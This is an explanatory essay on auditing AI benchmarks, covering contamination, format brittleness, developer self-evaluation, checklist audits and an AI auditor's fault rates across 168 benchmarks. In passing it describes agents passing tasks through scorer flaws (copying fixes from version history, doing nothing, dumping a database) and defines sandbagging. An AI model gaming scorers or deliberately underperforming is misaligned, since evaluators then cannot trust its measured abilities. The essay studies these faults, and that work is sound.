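# Auditing AI benchmarks across domains: contamination, format brittleness and developers' evaluation of their own models

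## What a benchmark score depends on and what an audit checks

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. John Pavlus's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes benchmarks as standardized tests and gives two examples of their influence. In 1987, the AI methods of the day failed to beat simple statistics on a US defence agency's speech benchmark, and interest and funding fell away for years. In 2012, a neural network's win on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, started the deep learning boom. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks, writes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that chief executives now recite benchmark results to shareholders.

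It therefore matters a good deal whether the scores are right, and some researchers have started to test the benchmarks themselves. A meta-evaluation is an evaluation of a benchmark, a reported score or an audit method rather than a model. Most are audits, in which someone looks for faults in a benchmark or a score. Where faults can occur depends on how a score is produced.

### From one question to one score

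A math benchmark might include this question: "A baker fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 95 rolls. How many are left?" The benchmark's author stores the question with its ground truth, the answer the benchmark treats as correct, which is 73. A program called the harness puts the question in a prompt, which may also contain a few worked examples and an instruction, such as to write the final answer after four hash marks. The harness sends the prompt to the model with a limit on the length of its response, and the model writes: "14 × 12 = 168, and 168 − 95 = 73. #### 73".

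The scorer first runs a short piece of code, the extractor, to pick out whatever follows the hash marks. A normalizing step then strips units and stray decimals, so that "73 rolls" and "73.0" both become 73. The scorer compares the result with the ground truth and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The harness repeats this for every task, and the published score is the average, (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n, where each x is the 1 or 0 from one task. A model with 900 matches on 1,000 tasks scores 90%.

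A model can do the arithmetic correctly and still score zero. If the length cap cuts its response off after "14 × 12 = 168", an extractor that takes the last number in the text returns 168, an intermediate result, instead of the final answer. If the response ends with "73, or about 6 dozen", the same extractor returns 6 instead of 73.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured both effects on GSM8K, a benchmark of 1,319 arithmetic word problems like the baker's. The small open model Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% with a cap of eight tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024. Verma then ran a single fixed set of the model's answers through three extractors. Taking the last number gave 90.37%, and taking the number after the hash marks gave 87.87%. A looser search for phrases like "answer is" gave 54.59%, because it often picked a number from the intermediate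 arithmetic. The extractor effect is more worrying than the cap effect, because few evaluators would leave the cap at eight tokens, while all three extraction rules look reasonable.

### Why one number cannot isolate ability

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, picture two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through it and the other by having seen the answer key. The marks alone cannot tell them apart. A benchmark score, they argue, is the joint product of at least five things: the system, the harness, the effort allowed, the tasks sampled and any contamination. Written as a formula, that is

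score = f(model, harness, effort, tasks, contamination),

and one published number is one equation with five unknowns.

The harness matters most for agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a command line. For agents, it also determines which tools the model has, how much of its earlier work it can still access and when it must stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from public leaderboards. In one, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, under a standard harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9 points separating the six leading models under the standard harness. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that results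 for the same model, harness and tasks also differed by 6 points depending on how much memory and processing power each task could use.

The effect can be smaller. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models under three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rates stayed within 8 points across the harnesses, although the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times.

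Effort, usually counted in tokens, also affects scores unevenly. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the token budget on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, from one million to ten million. Six models gained 11.7 points on average, though this figure comes from only 12 problems. On SWE-bench Pro, where evaluators already allow large budgets, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points.

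A score also depends on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings with one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and got averages from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI did not count this as a real difference, and a rough calculation shows why. The standard error of a proportion p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 3 points for 77% on 198 questions. The 95% interval is therefore roughly 71% to 83%, which includes all of these averages.

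Contamination is the hardest of the five to establish from outside. Language models train on huge crawls of the internet, and Hardt notes that evaluators neither know nor control what data from them a given model was trained on. A worse model may score higher because its training data prepared it better for the test.

To attribute a difference in scores to the model, an evaluator has to hold the other factors constant or vary them on purpose. For the harness, Zhang and colleagues accept either using one for all models or running every model under several and reporting how much of the variation comes from each. Using one harness requires fewer runs, but the resulting ranking holds only under that harness.

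Model rankings are sometimes more stable than absolute scores. Hardt reports that in the ImageNet years, rankings carried over from one dataset to another even where accuracies did not, but he does not think today's language model benchmarks share that stability. For agents, the stability of rankings depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) gives a coefficient for how well different harnesses agree in ranking the same models on the same tasks. It was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, though the second figure has a very wide margin of error.

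### Reliability and construct validity

Two ideas from educational and psychological testing help sort these problems. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability people say it measures. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes this ability, the "construct", as something nobody can observe directly.

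A test can be perfectly reliable and still not valid. In the benchmark τ-bench, an agent plays a customer service worker, and for some of the airline tasks the right outcome is to refuse a refund and leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an agent that does nothing and passes 38% of the airline tasks. Its score is the same every time the test is repeated, but that score doesn't measure skill at serving customers.

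A scorer can be consistent without being valid. Many benchmarks use a second language model as a judge that picks the better of two answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, note that a judge which always prefers the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Two of the judges they tested showed a weaker form of this, with repeatability above 0.95 and a marked preference for one position.

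Validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains this view in a primer on measurement theory and gives two main ways an interpretation can fail. First, the test may leave out part of what it is meant to measure. For example, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight or self-replication, two capabilities that matter for losing control of an AI system. Second, the score may depend on something the test isn't meant to measure. Verma's 87.87% is a fair measure of how often a model solves the problem and puts the answer after the hash marks, but it is too low as a measure of arithmetic ability alone.

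### Three recurring faults

Contamination occurs when a model gets information about a task's answer other than by using the ability being tested, either during training or during the test itself. Angulo and colleagues mention coding tasks where the test environment includes the project's version history, which still contains the programmers' own fix for the bug. An agent that reads the history can copy the fix.

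Format brittleness is a change in score caused by the layout of the prompt or the required form of the answer, while the task stays the same. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, always preceded by the same five worked examples. When he changed only the order of the examples, the score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. He tried five orders on one model, so the range is weak evidence of how large the effect usually is.

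Self-evaluation means that a developer runs, reports or grades tests of its own models. Unlike contamination and format brittleness, it is a conflict of interest rather than an error in itself, and the scores may be sound. When Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its independent runs, most matched closely. But developers make choices that outsiders may not notice. For example, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, another coding benchmark, because of trouble with the test infrastructure.

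### What an audit examines

An auditor can start by checking a benchmark's documentation. For the baker's benchmark, it should explain what the benchmark is meant to measure and how the scorer treats "73 rolls". An audit of a single task checks the question, the ground truth and the scoring code, and would catch an answer key that mistakenly gives 83. Some faults show up only in the record of a test run, such as the model looking up the answer on the web. For a published score, the auditor asks which harness, token cap and number of attempts were used. Such details are often missing. Of 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports that Angulo and colleagues examined, 13% fully stated the effort allowed.

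Auditors who want to compare benchmarks apply the same questions, rules of evidence and severity scale to all of them. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) did this for 168 benchmarks, using an AI auditor with the same instructions throughout. The auditor had to point to the file behind each finding and grade the finding 0 for no issue, 1 for an issue that enough expertise can overcome, or 2 for an issue that makes the task unsolvable.

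Without a common protocol, two audits could find the same defects in the same tasks and still report different fault rates because they classify those defects differently. For example, the auditor in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) uses four grades of severity instead of three, and it classifies any problem that could be either a bad instruction or a bad ground truth as a bad instruction.

### How far to trust the auditor

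An auditor who follows a shared protocol can still be wrong, and may be more accurate in some subjects than in others. Checking this requires a second opinion. Suppose an auditor and a panel of experts review the same 100 tasks, and we treat the panel's verdicts as correct.

| | Experts: faulty | Experts: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor: faulty | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Auditor: sound | 3 | 77 | 80 |
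| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the auditor's findings that are real faults, which here is 12 of 20, or 60%. Recall is the share of the real faults that the auditor finds, which is 12 of 15, or 80%. An auditor who flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, so neither figure means much alone.

Real audits rarely have a complete list of faults to check against. Wang and colleagues used 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had independently repaired. The AI auditor reported 24 findings and identified 14 of the 21 issues, so its recall was 66.7% (14/21) and its precision was 58.3% (14/24). The precision is a lower bound because the other ten findings may include real faults that the maintainers missed.

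Often neither party has a claim to the truth, as when two people code the same documents. Then the question is how well they agree. In the table the two verdicts match on 12 + 77 tasks, an agreement of 89%. But most tasks are sound, and two people who handed out their verdicts at random in these proportions would agree often too: on "faulty" with probability 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, and on "sound" with probability 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, which makes 0.71 in all. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

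κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.89 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.62.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. An auditor who called all 100 tasks sound would agree with the experts 85% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one verdict dominates. In a study by Angulo and colleagues, two coders agreed on 79% of documents when coding for one type of contamination, but kappa was 0.00. Angulo and colleagues attribute the zero to how few documents mentioned that type, and a statistic less sensitive to rarity came out at 0.89. They add that the coders agreed almost entirely on documents that did not mention it, so we don't yet know how well they would agree on documents that do.

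## Experts scoring benchmarks against a checklist

The simplest way to apply one protocol to many benchmarks is to have experts read each benchmark's paper, code and website, answer the same list of questions, and turn the answers into scores. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, November 2024) audited 24 benchmarks this way, and the two later checklists described below both cite it.

### The 46 criteria of BetterBench

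Reuel and colleagues interviewed more than 20 people, including policymakers, AI researchers and people who build or use models and benchmarks. They also read advice on benchmarking from other fields, such as bioinformatics and transistor hardware. They kept the 46 criteria that a benchmark's developer controls and that they and their interviewees agreed on. They left out anything that depends heavily on context or that an outsider would struggle to verify, such as how easily someone could raise a model's score without improving the ability being tested.

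The criteria cover the design, implementation, documentation and maintenance stages of a benchmark's life. A fifth stage, retirement, has no criteria because most of the benchmarks were still in use.

Each criterion earns 15 points if the benchmark fully meets it, 10 if it partly meets it, 5 if the developers mention the issue without addressing it, and 0 otherwise. For example, on the human performance criterion, a benchmark gets 15 points if its developers report how well people do on it and how they measured this, 10 if they report only the figure, 5 if they mention human performance only in passing, and 0 if they don't mention it. The score for a stage is the average over the criteria that apply, and Reuel and colleagues treat 10 or more as reasonably good.

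They favoured widely used benchmarks. Sixteen of the 24 tested foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as language models), including MMLU, GPQA and GSM8K. The other eight tested systems such as game-playing programs and medical image classifiers. At least two authors scored each benchmark separately and then agreed on a joint score, so the published scores do not show how often the scorers disagreed at first.

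| Stage | Criteria | Example of a criterion | Average score (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 14 | The developers define the ability they test | 10.8 |
| Implementation | 10 | A script reproduces the published results | 6.2 |
| Documentation | 19 | The developers describe the benchmark's limitations | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | 3 | Users can find a contact person | 9.6 |

The benchmarks scored worst on implementation. Of the 24, 17 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the results in the original paper, and another 4 had a script for only some of the results. The average score for providing such a script was 3.75. Reporting of statistical significance averaged 5.62, and the developers of 14 benchmarks had neither tested the same model more than once nor reported any uncertainty. Almost none of the 24 came with standardized metadata, a machine-readable description of the dataset.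 Only 3 had a build status, an automatic sign that the latest version of the code runs.

MMLU had the lowest overall score, 5.5, while GPQA got 11.0. The developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini had all reported results on both without mentioning any difference in quality.

The three later stages also feed into a usability score, in which each stage counts in proportion to its number of applicable criteria:

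usability = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + n₃s₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃),

where n is the number of criteria in a stage and s is the stage's score. Putting in the averages from the table gives (10 × 6.2 + 19 × 10.1 + 3 × 9.6) / 32 ≈ 8.8, close to the published 8.7, which leaves out criteria that did not apply. Documentation supplies 19 of the 32 criteria, or about 59% of the weight. A developer can therefore raise this score a good deal by writing things down, without changing a single question.

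### Coding 445 benchmark papers

Reuel and colleagues assessed only 24 benchmarks and deliberately left out construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines construct validity across far more benchmarks, though in less detail.

They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then removed 1,251 papers that introduced no benchmark, 92 that needed media other than text and images, and 324 that were mainly about something else. The 29 expert reviewers rejected 77 of the remaining 522 by hand.

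To check the automatic step, the team sorted 50 randomly chosen papers themselves. The model had kept 8 of the 9 papers that belonged in the review, a recall of 89%, and 2 that did not, a precision of 80%. The wrongly kept papers did little harm because people looked at every paper the model kept. Recall matters more because the reviewers never saw the papers it removed. Because the recall estimate rests on only nine papers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 98%.

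The reviewers then filled in a codebook, a fixed set of questions about each paper. It covers the phenomenon (what the benchmark is meant to measure), the exercise used to measure it, the metric, and the claims the authors make from the results. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the exercise is solving school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer.

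Most papers (78.2%) defined their phenomenon. The reviewers judged that 47.8% of those papers used a contested definition, meaning that many rival definitions exist or that none is clear. Papers on "harmlessness" often have this problem.

The reviewers also looked at where the questions came from and found that 12.3% of papers used only convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data is at hand. Another 27.0% combined it with other methods. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from old AIME questions is a poor test of how well a model handles larger numbers.

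Of the papers, 84% used neither uncertainty estimates nor statistical tests to compare results. In BetterBench, the corresponding share was 14 of 24 benchmarks, or 58%. The figures are compatible because Reuel and colleagues also gave credit for repeated runs and chose better-known benchmarks. In both samples, most developers published differences between models without showing that the differences were larger than noise.

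How far can we trust the reviewers' judgements? Two of them independently coded each of 46 papers, and the team measured agreement with the Brennan–Prediger kappa. This differs from Cohen's kappa in assuming that chance would spread answers evenly over the k options:

κ = (observed − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Agreement averaged 0.524 over 30 questions, which is moderate, but it was much lower on some of the questions behind the headline results. The reviewers agreed 49% of the time on whether a definition was contested (κ = 0.32). Their answers on sampling, where they could tick several options, overlapped by 38% on average (κ = 0.12). They agreed 54% of the time on whether the paper defined its phenomenon at all, a yes-or-no question on which random answers would agree 50% of the time (κ = 2 × 0.537 − 1 ≈ 0.07).

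This weakens the 47.8% figure in particular, because careless coding would also push the share towards one half. Readers can reasonably conclude that contested definitions are common, but they can't rely on the verdict on any single paper. The figure for statistical tests is probably firmer, since it is usually easy to see whether a paper has error bars, but Bean and colleagues list no agreement figure for that question.

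Their eight recommendations include three steps against contamination, which they expect even when model developers act in good faith. They also count a slower process as contamination in effect, in which researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark until those techniques fit it too closely. Developers of a new benchmark should test it for contamination, keep some questions unpublished for later use, and check whether the source material already appears in common training data. The first step depends on how well the available tests detect contamination. Unpublished questions help with both problems because nobody has trained a model on them or tuned a method to them.

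Reuel and colleagues recommend placing a canary string, a unique piece of text, in every benchmark file. A model developer can then search the training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. Reuel and colleagues admit that a benchmark's developer cannot make anyone do this.

### Separating the task from the scorer

Agents are harder to grade than models that answer questions, because an agent acts in an environment for many steps and the scorer has to judge the state it leaves behind. Zhu, Jin and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for this case, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. It splits the path from ability to score into two links:

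has the ability ⇔ completes the task ⇔ passes the scorer.

Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that an agent passes if and only if it has completed the task.

The team used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable web applications, and found faults in both task validity and outcome validity. One attack uses the command SLEEP to make a database pause, which reveals whether a guess about its contents is right. The scorer looked for the word SLEEP in the database log, but the word can appear there without the database running the command. This fault in outcome validity inflated measured performance by 32.5%. Another attack was to make the application contact a forbidden server. Agents could complete this task without attacking anything, because they were on the same internal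 network as the server and could contact it themselves. Closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

Zhu and colleagues also assessed ten popular agent benchmarks, giving 1 point for each check passed and 0 for each failed. Seven benchmarks had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. They then ran experiments to confirm the faults and measure their effect, which neither of the other two audits did.

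One of the ten was τ-bench, the customer service benchmark on which an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. The experiments also showed that an agent that prints the whole database passes a few tasks, because the scorer for those tasks only checks whether the reply contains a certain piece of text from the database.

The do-nothing agent's success on τ-bench could reasonably count as a failure of either task validity or outcome validity. The paper's introduction presents it as a failure of task validity, but the detailed assessment gives τ-bench full marks on all ten task checks and records the fault under outcome validity. If completing the task means leaving the database unchanged, the agent completes it without any skill, and the task is at fault. But if the agent must recognize that the rules forbid the refund and tell the customer so, it has not completed the task,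 and the scorer is wrong to pass it. The first reading would raise the number of benchmarks with faults in task validity from seven to eight, on the same evidence.

The distinction still helps someone repairing a benchmark decide whether to rewrite the task or the scorer. Benchmark developers now also use the checklist on their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, applies the checklist's three parts to its own benchmark of scientific machine learning. It describes keeping the agent away from the test data and having a separate agent compute the scores, and it names the lack of a human baseline as the main gap.

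### What reviewers miss when they read the documentation

None of the 46 criteria in BetterBench requires a reviewer to solve a question or check an answer. A benchmark could get full marks even if its answer key gave 83 instead of 73 for the question about the baker's rolls.

Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified full marks for task validity and passed it on whether anyone had verified its test cases. Yet they cite an earlier study in which incorrect code passed the tests on 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks, and they report that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong because the tests missed such errors. The pass on verification looks like a human reviewer's mistake, because the reason they recorded was that the paper "does not mention any verification process", which seems a reason to fail it.

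A benchmark can also fail many checks and still be sound. Bean and colleagues applied their own recommendations to GSM8K and found no canary string, no unpublished questions and no analysis of the models' errors. They still concluded that it is generally valid for grade-school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores over time.

Some criteria are only rough stand-ins for quality. In BetterBench, a benchmark gets full marks for its feedback channel if users have no open complaints on its code page. Reuel and colleagues point out in a footnote that a lack of complaints might only mean that hardly anyone uses the benchmark.

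They do not claim that a high score makes a benchmark valid. They think judging construct validity would take detailed work by experts in each field, and that their criteria give only a minimum assurance of quality. They defend the access criteria mainly by arguing that outsiders need the evaluation code to check whether a benchmark is reliable.

I find no good answer to that defence where code and data are concerned, and the work on agents supports it.

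Zhu and colleagues chose their ten benchmarks only from those with open code, and they could hardly have found the faults in τ-bench without it. This is a reason for checklists to score whether code is open. The case for scoring code comments or a quick-start guide is weaker, because these make a benchmark easier to use but reveal little about its answers.

Reuel and colleagues also concede that developers could game the assessment by meeting only the easy criteria. They reply that such a benchmark would still be better than one that meets none. That is true when comparing a benchmark with its own earlier version, but not when comparing two different benchmarks, since the one with better documentation may have worse questions. This would matter if regulators accepted only benchmarks above a certain score, as Reuel and colleagues suggest.

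Checklists that developers fill in themselves need extra caution. Reuel and colleagues filled in their own checklist for BetterBench and answered "yes" to having a requirements file, a list of the software the code needs, because they would release one on publication. Under their scoring rules, a file that developers mention but do not provide earns 5 points out of 15.

Finding wrong answers requires checking the tasks one at a time, as Wang and colleagues had an AI auditor do. Testing construct validity requires different methods, such as using factor analysis to look for shared abilities behind scores on many benchmarks.

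### Why counting criticisms does not measure faults

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, collects the findings of about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 that criticize benchmarks.

They sorted the criticisms into nine groups. Several match findings from the audits above: poor data and documentation, weak construct validity, and gaming, which includes contamination. Critics also complain repeatedly that benchmarks concentrate on English text, that models soon reach the top scores, and that researchers adopt a benchmark because others cite it. The remaining groups concern commercial pressure, neglect of the social setting in which people use AI, and risks that nobody has thought to test for.

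One of their examples is a fault that a checklist reviewer would probably miss. An image classifier that seemed to recognize collapsed lungs in X-rays was actually detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Nobody had realized that many of the positive training images showed a drain. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%.

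The review is useful for learning what can go wrong with benchmarks, but not for estimating how often it does. Eriksson and colleagues started from well-cited critical papers and followed their references and later citations. They kept papers whose main purpose was to point out problems and by default excluded papers that introduced new benchmarks, so a study that found a benchmark sound was unlikely to be included. They also looked for diverse concerns and ran extra searches when they found a new one, such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

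Even a complete collection of criticisms would not show how common each flaw is among benchmarks, because it counts papers. Suppose 20 papers discuss wrong answers in one famous benchmark, and one paper shows that 300 of 1,000 obscure benchmarks have no human baseline. Counting papers would make wrong answers look 20 times as common as missing baselines, although wrong answers affect one benchmark and missing baselines affect 300. Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. More than half of the studies date from 2023 or later, which could mean that benchmarks got worse, or only that more people were studying them.

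Figures can also change when one paper cites another. Eriksson and colleagues write that only four of the 24 benchmarks in BetterBench had scripts to replicate their results. BetterBench reports that four had scripts for some of their results, and its counts imply that another three had scripts for all of them.

To estimate how common a fault is, researchers need to define a set of benchmarks, examine all of them or a random sample, and count both the sound and the faulty ones. Bean and colleagues come closest to this, but their percentages cover only papers from six academic conferences. They note that their method misses benchmarks companies release without formal peer review.

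## An AI auditor applied to 168 benchmarks in nine domains

Wang and colleagues ran Auto Benchmark Audit, a system that counts faults in individual tasks, on 168 benchmarks. Some are benchmarks that companies rely on, cited in at least two of the release reports for five recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The rest are academic benchmarks from the 2025 benchmark track of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The researchers excluded benchmarks with subjective grading, such as those for creative writing, and benchmarks for specialized systems such as speech recognizers.

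### How the auditor reaches a finding

Benchmarks store their tasks in different ways. A task in Terminal-Bench 2 is a folder of files with its own software environment, while a task in GPQA is a question with an answer. An AI agent called the evidence collector converts the tasks to a common format. It downloads the benchmark's code, data and paper, works out what counts as a single task, and writes and runs a script that creates a record for each one. Each record contains the instruction and reference answer, the location of the scoring code and any reference solution, and notes on where to look. A manifest lists all the tasks.

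Another agent, the auditor, then examines one task at a time. It runs on Claude Opus 4.7 and starts afresh with each task, so its findings on one task cannot influence the next. Its instructions are to open every file in the record before drawing conclusions, and to report nothing if the evidence does not support a fault. It is also told to imagine five competent developers who see only the prompt, and to consider the task faulty if the tests would reject most of their solutions.

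Each finding includes a description of the fault, a suggested fix and one of three categories. In an instruction fault, the prompt omits, obscures or misstates something a solver needs. In an environment fault, the software, files or resources conflict with the prompt, as when the prompt tells an agent to inspect a project's history with a program that isn't installed. In an evaluation fault, the scorer rejects correct solutions or accepts wrong ones, or the ground truth is wrong.

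The three severity levels are meant to separate unclear tasks from hard ones. A clear but very difficult task gets level 0, and so does a vague prompt that any specialist would understand. Level 1 is a minor fault and level 2 a major one. Level 2 is supposed to mean that a task is unsolvable, but the auditor's instructions also include tasks whose tests are too broad, which can make them too easy to pass.

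The auditor has two modes. In static mode it reads only the task's definition. In trajectory mode it also reads records of agents attempting the task, including the test results. On eight benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited both ways, trajectory mode found major faults in 8.5 percentage points more tasks. Static mode agreed with only about 53% of the major verdicts from trajectory mode. The fault rates for all 168 benchmarks come from static mode, which costs about 60 cents per task and is cheaper to apply widely because it needs no test runs.

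### Three faults in detail

One task in Terminal-Bench 2 asks an agent to install Windows 3.11 in QEMU, a program that imitates a computer. The prompt requires that other programs be able to send keyboard input to QEMU. The agent can arrange this in many ways, including through a network connection or a socket (a special file through which programs exchange data), but the test tries only a socket at the path /tmp/qemu-monitor.sock.

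The auditor compared the prompt with the test and found that the test requires a specific path the prompt never mentions. The reference solution passes because it happens to use that path. A competent system administrator who read only the prompt would have no reason to choose it, so the auditor reported a major instruction fault. It suggested either stating the path in the prompt or making the test accept any working connection. A human reviewer agreed with the finding.

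The benchmark's maintainers have since repaired this task and 27 others. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the original and repaired versions, and the average pass rate on the Windows task rose from 0% to 23.3%. The fault had been blocking valid solutions, but the task is also hard, since most attempts still fail after the repair.

An auditor can find some format faults just by reading the scorer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a test that compares a program's output with a stored string ending in a line break, so a program that prints the right content without the line break fails. Similarly, a task in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text code for chemical structures, but the scorer looked for drug names, so an agent that followed the instruction would fail. Only test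 runs can show how many points a given model loses to such a fault.

The auditor also catches errors in answer keys. A question in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, shows a painting and asks what kind of place the artist made it for. The answer key lists a royal palace. The auditor identified the painting as Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* in the convent of San Marco in Florence, so the correct option is a religious institution.

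### Fault rates by domain

In static mode the auditor reported 14,024 major faults in 8,819 of the 34,285 tasks it examined, or 25.7%. Another 15.1% had only minor faults.

| Domain | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major fault | Tasks with only minor faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
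| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Multimodal (images and text) | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Retrieval (finding and using documents) | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| All | 168 | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

Instruction faults make up 65% of faults in mathematics and 69% in science, where the scorer usually just compares an answer with a key. Evaluation faults make up 57% in retrieval and 51% in safety, where many benchmarks use rubrics or a language model as a judge. Environment faults are almost absent from mathematics and science but more common in agentic, professional and multimodal benchmarks.

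Wang and colleagues link high fault rates to complicated environments and grading. Coding does not fit this pattern well, since its benchmarks often need elaborate software environments and test suites, yet it has the second-lowest rate. This may be because static mode misses faults that only appear when code runs. In Terminal-Bench 2, static mode found major faults in 5 of the 89 tasks and minor ones in another 19, whereas the maintainers eventually repaired 28.

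The 25.7% is also not an estimate for all tasks in these benchmarks, because small benchmarks are heavily overrepresented among the tasks audited. The auditor examined all 50 tasks from a finance benchmark, but only 200 of the more than one million in a mathematics benchmark.

A few benchmarks also raise the fault rates for whole domains. In safety, the auditor found major faults in 197 of 200 tasks from BenchmarkCards and 115 of 116 from PrefCleanBench, but in only 6 of 200 from SAGE-Eval. The median safety benchmark had a rate of about 27%, well below the domain's 42.2%. The medians for medicine and mathematics were about 32% and 6%. (These medians use the counts for each benchmark, which add up to slightly fewer faulty tasks than the domain totals.) The typical benchmark thus has a lower fault rate than the table suggests, but the rate in mathematics is still much lower than in safety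 or medicine.

### Comparing the findings with known faults

Wang and colleagues tested their auditor against three lists of known faults. On two of the lists, they also compared it with BenchGuard, a simpler auditor from *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* BenchGuard puts a task's instruction, reference solution, scoring script and environment into a single prompt and asks a model to look for conflicts between them. For this comparison, both auditors ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The figures in brackets include partial matches, where the auditor pointed to the right area but not the exact problem.

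| Known faults | Auditor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 (21) | Auto Benchmark Audit | 66.7% (81.0%) | 58.3% (70.8%) |
| BixBench (24) | Auto Benchmark Audit | 62.5% (79.2%) | 50.0% (71.4%) |
| BixBench (24) | BenchGuard | 54.2% (79.2%) | 38.7% (67.7%) |
| ScienceAgentBench (12) | Auto Benchmark Audit | 83.3% (91.7%) | 40.7% (51.9%) |
| ScienceAgentBench (12) | BenchGuard | 83.3% (91.7%) | not given (58.1%) |

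The lists differ in how independent they are. The maintainers' repairs to Terminal-Bench 2 did not draw on Wang and colleagues' findings, but Buchanan and colleagues explain that an AI audit workflow helped produce the repairs. If AI auditors tend to notice and overlook the same faults, the list is missing some faults that Auto Benchmark Audit would also miss, and the tool's measured recall is higher than its true recall. Wang and colleagues also excluded four repaired tasks from the list because those repairs only adjusted resources or reference solutions.

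The ScienceAgentBench list is even less independent, because BenchGuard itself found the 12 faults and the benchmark's authors then confirmed them. High recall on this list shows that an auditor can detect faults BenchGuard had already found.

BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, offers the cleanest comparison, because human experts revised 17 of 50 tasks without using BenchGuard. Auto Benchmark Audit found 15 of the 24 faults behind those revisions and BenchGuard found 13, a difference too small to rank the two. Both teams used a language model to judge whether a finding matched a known fault. With five auditor models together, BenchGuard found 20, 19 or 17 faults, depending on which of three models its developers used as the judge.

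BenchGuard found 13 of the BixBench faults with Opus 4.6 alone and 20 with all five models, for under $15. Using all five also made more work for reviewers, because the models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or false alarms.

As with Terminal-Bench 2, the precision figures for the other two lists are lower bounds. For BixBench, BenchGuard's developers reviewed 272 findings that did not exactly match any known fault. They judged 24 to be strong evidence of a fault, and removing duplicates left five problems. In one, the reference solution drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models flagged this, but the experts had not listed it.

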